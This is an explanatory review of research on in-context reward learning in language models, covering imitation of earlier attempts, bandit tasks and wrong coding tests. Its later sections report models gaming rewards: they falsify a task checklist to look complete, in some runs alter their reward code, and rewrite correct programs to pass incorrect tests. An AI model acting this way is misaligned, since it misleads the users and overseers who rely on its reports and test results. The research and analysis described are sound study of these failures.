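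The count of 14 probably understates the effect of rewards. The 213 pairs without improvement provide little evidence about which rewards would support learning, so the relevant count is 14 out of 147. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would score highest in about a third of these pairs by chance. The observed share is 10%, probably because ties are common on problems where the model gets the same score whatever the rewards, and the team counted ties as evidence that the reward didn't matter.

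### Copying earlier attempts

Kwon's team propose that the model mostly imitates what it sees. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier programs for a problem, generated 500 new ones and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten. When the prompt left out the earlier programs, 16.3% of the new ones still matched. Showing the earlier programs without rewards raised this to 34.3%. With true rewards, the rate was about 30%. Setting all rewards to 0 lowered it only to about 27%, and explicitly telling the model to try something different left it at about 30%.

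The next table shows how often the model copied the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring of the ten programs.

| What the prompt contains | Copies the worst (%) | Copies the best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Ten programs without rewards | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Ten programs with true rewards | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| The same, but with this program's reward flipped | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| True rewards, with this program placed last | 3.2 | 13.2 |
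| True rewards, with a short written thought before the answer | 1.3 | 5.7 |

Every effect of the reward was in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, but moving the best program to the end of the list had a much larger effect. Kwon's team also measured how much including a program in the prompt raised its log-probability per token. For the worst program, the increase was 0.416 without a reward, which makes each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. Its true, low reward reduced the increase to 0.360, and a false, high reward raised it to 0.474. The larger of these two shifts, 0.058, is about 14% of the effect of showing the program without a reward.

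The 14% figure understates the reward's effect because it compares a false reward with no reward. The difference between a false reward and a true one is 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the program. The reward mattered more than exposure for the best program, where showing the program raised the copying rate by 0.7 points and adding its true reward raised it by another 1.2. The last row of the table suggests that reasoning helps the model use rewards. The model copied the best program more than four times as often as the worst when it produced a short thought first, but at a similar rate when it didn't.

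Earlier attempts seem to help the model equally whether or not they are correct. Kwon and colleagues shuffled the lines of programs in the prompt, mixed the lines of two programs, or inserted a random token that broke the code. In each case, the average score on MBPP+ stayed between 0.24 and 0.25, the same as with intact programs. It fell to 0.12 when the attempts came from a different problem. Broken code can still suggest a useful function or a sensible approach, which may be all that the model takes from it. Kwon's team compare this to the known result that, in ordinary in-context learning, randomly labelled examples often work almost as well as correctly labelled ones.

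### Why the two results differ

Song's team mainly used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B. Kwon's team ran its detailed experiments on a 9-billion-parameter model and tested none with more than 100 billion parameters. Larger models may well make better use of rewards, but neither study shows this, because nobody has flipped the rewards for GPT-4.1 in the Game of 24.

The rewards also carried different amounts of information. In the Game of 24, a score for every step shows where an attempt went wrong, while a program that passes 60% of its tests gets a single number that doesn't identify the mistake. Even on ScienceWorld, the only benchmark both groups used, Song's team printed a reward after every action, whereas Kwon's prompt described the numbers as the total for each past episode. Qwen-3.5-9B was also very weak at ScienceWorld. In one experiment, its average score was below −30 no matter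 which kind of earlier attempt was in its prompt, because a fatal mistake can subtract 100 points. When almost every episode goes badly, there are few successes for even accurate rewards to identify.

Rewards given in words had more effect than numbers. When Kwon's team replaced the ScienceWorld scores with four labels from "failure" to "success", swapping good and bad labels noticeably lowered the model's performance, while the same swap with numbers had made no visible difference. Random rewards had also impaired Llama's predictions in the small grid that Demircan's team used, where a single positive reward marked the goal. A model may therefore respond to rewards whose meaning is obvious and largely ignore a number such as 0.6.

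The instructions explain less. Kwon's prompt for the programming problems mentioned only the success rates of earlier attempts, but the ScienceWorld prompt told the model to imitate high-return episodes and avoid repeating low-return ones. Their main result also held when the prompt told the model to explore, to exploit or to reason about the rewards.

Kwon's experiments are clearly better controlled than Song's, since they change only the rewards in the prompt. They show that improvement as the record grows isn't by itself evidence of reinforcement learning, which removes much of the support for Song's broader conclusion. The abstract-writing test is the hardest of Song's results to explain as imitation, because a model could hardly learn from copying earlier attempts which words appear in an abstract it has never seen.

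### Bandits, where only the reward is informative

An earlier program can help a model even if its reward is wrong, because the program itself contains ideas. In a bandit task, an earlier action such as pressing the blue button contains no ideas, so the model can find the best arm only by using the rewards. Bandits are therefore a cleaner test of whether a model can use rewards.

Early results were poor. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 settled early on a worse button in more than 60% of runs and never returned to the best one. The team tried 32 prompt designs, and only GPT-4 with one of them explored well. That prompt hinted at the need to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning,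 and replaced the raw history with the number of presses and the average reward for each button. GPT-4 failed without that summary, so it could apparently reason about the averages but not reliably work them out from a long list.

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) found much better learning in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The model sorts a stream of messages into categories, and after each guess it receives a reward that indicates only whether the guess was right. On bank customers' questions with 77 categories, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Removing or inverting the rewards eliminated almost all of the improvement, the opposite of what Kwon's team found with models of similar size. The model also learned, though less well, when the team replaced the category names with meaningless labels.

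The contradiction shrinks because, in the versions that worked best, a program used the reward to remove wrong guesses before they reached the model. The model then only had to copy good examples, which is close to ordinary in-context learning. It failed to learn when the prompt listed all past guesses, right and wrong, but learned something when the prompt contained only a random tenth of them. Monea and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at learning from mistakes unless they reason explicitly, which agrees with Kwon's finding that a low reward hardly stops a model from repeating a bad program.

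Later studies still report too little exploration. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), which used bandits with as few as two arms, models often committed early to a worse arm unless the prompt told them to explore. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can help on familiar kinds of bandit, but asks whether lower average regret means that a model has learned to explore robustly.

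*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested newer models and found that the names of the arms can override the rewards. The three arms gave average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. Regret ranges from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the names were random strings and rewards didn't vary, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.16 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 0.15, about the same as UCB. When the researchers named the worst arm "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose to 0.79, while Gemini's rose only to 0.27. In a version about recommending clothes, a third model, OLMo 3.1 32B, chose the worst arm every time, for a regret of 1.00.

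OLMo never tried the other arms, so its context never contained the higher rewards. It failed to explore, and the result doesn't show whether it would have chosen a reward of 25 over one of 75 if its context had included every reward.

The team also subtracted 100 from every reward, so the arms gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75. The best arm and the gaps between the arms stayed the same, but the models explored far more and relied less on the names. Austin and colleagues suggest that models compare rewards with a scale learned from text, on which negative numbers are bad. The result is also compatible with a simple value learner that starts with an estimate of zero for each arm. Such a learner would behave in much the same way, because after a reward of −25 every untried arm would have a higher estimate.

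Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is also one of the six models Kwon's team tested. It was reward-sensitive on only 2 of 30 problems in each programming benchmark, yet it matched UCB on bandits with meaningless names. The bandit prompt gave each arm's average reward, which made the task easier, and the studies may have allowed different amounts of reasoning. Still, a model that can use rewards this well doesn't always do so, and model size can't be the whole explanation. It seems to rely on rewards when nothing else in the prompt suggests what to do. All of these models are small or mid-sized by late-2026 standards, so stronger ones may behave differently.

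### When only a misleading answer scores well

Rewards in the context can also lead a model away from what its user wants. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing the intended task. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) studied four OpenAI models of the time in simulated tasks that another group had designed to tempt models into gaming. In the main task, the model finds a checklist of work for an experiment. Some of the items assigned to it are unfinished, and it is too late to do them. An honest report scores −1, and the model can score 1 only by making the list appear complete. After a low score, the model receives a prompt with its reward and a request to reflect on how to improve, then tries again.

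GPT-4o mini never gamed this task in 10,000 separate single attempts, but it did so in 2% of 512 runs with repeated attempts and reflection. More tries alone can't account for the difference. That result means the true rate for a single attempt is probably below 0.03%, so even ten independent attempts would find the strategy in at most 0.3% of runs. The more capable models gamed the task more often, in up to 97% of runs, and after fewer rounds. In the most extreme task, a model could alter the code that computes its reward, but reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to do so.

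The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its own high-scoring attempts at a series of such tasks. The fine-tuned model altered its reward code in a few test cases in two of the three training runs that used attempts collected through repeated tries with reflection. It never did so in the three runs that used single tries, though two of those ended early for lack of successful examples. Training a model on its own attempts can therefore carry a strategy it first found in context into its weights.

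These numbers don't measure how much the displayed reward contributes. A single attempt lacks the earlier attempts and the request to reflect, as well as the score. The prompt told the models that they were in training and that their reward came from a model of human preferences, so they may have taken a low score as a sign that the user was dissatisfied. Running the same dialogue without the score, or with a high score for honest reports, would separate these influences. Gaming is also the only way to get a high score on these tasks, a situation that will be less common in ordinary use.

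### Coding models that follow wrong tests

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a more everyday situation, in which some of a programmer's tests are wrong. For each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected results of two of the four visible tests, so that no correct program could pass all four. After each attempt, they showed the model one test that its program had failed and let it revise the program. They then checked the program against hidden tests, which were all correct. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed the hidden tests.

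| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, further trained on coding | 47.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| The same, with wrong tests added to the training | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.5 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both broke correct programs to satisfy wrong tests. GPT-5 tended to repair them when the next test was correct, so its score went up and down. Claude's errors accumulated, although it improved from one revision to the next on the original problems, where the tests were correct.

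The revised programs rarely contained an obvious trick. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the harmful revisions into types, and its labels matched theirs on 47 of 50 examples. For most models, the largest group consisted of programs that solved a different problem from the one in the instructions. Another large group added a rule that looked general but happened to fit the incorrect test. Special cases for a single input were less common, except in the further trained Qwen3 8B, where they made up about half.

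### Reward, obedience or habit

In both studies, a model could be trying to raise a number it sees, doing what it infers the user wants, or repeating habits from its training. *Honesty to Subterfuge* fits the first explanation best, since its models stopped being honest after a low score. But the instructions asked them to improve that score, so a model that was only following instructions might do the same.

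Obedience is the more natural explanation for the coding models' behavior. A failing test usually means that the program is wrong, and a user who supplies a test normally wants the program to pass it. In one example, an incorrect test required a program to classify 0 as prime. The model added a special case for 0 and wrote in a comment that the feedback required it, which suggests that it wasn't trying to hide a trick. GPT-5 also reversed its changes whenever a new test came up, which looks more like following the latest message than consistently trying to pass as many tests as possible.

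Training also affects how often a model makes harmful revisions. After reinforcement learning on programming, the number made by Qwen3 8B rose from 229 to 855. This partly reflects greater skill, since *COBALT* counted a revision only if the new program passed all the correct visible tests and at least one wrong one. The loss in accuracy after eight revisions rose only from 10% of the initial score to 12%. Adding wrong tests to the training reduced the count to 85, and the model then improved over its revisions even when some of the tests were wrong. On a separate benchmark with correct tests, its score fell from 38.0% to 37.4%, possibly because it had become more reluctant to accept feedback.

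The Decision-Pretrained Transformer that Sasnauskas and colleagues trained on false rewards showed the same pattern, but either result could occur without the model having a goal of raising the displayed number. Researchers could test for such a goal more directly by telling a model that its score comes from a faulty counter and that the user doesn't care about it. An obedient model should then ignore the score, while a model that pursues displayed rewards should still try to raise it. Habit is harder to rule out, since a model might keep trying to raise the score only because higher scores were always better in its training. Researchers could check for this by rewarding an action that training never favoured, such as choosing one of two meaningless words, and then reversing which word earns the reward.
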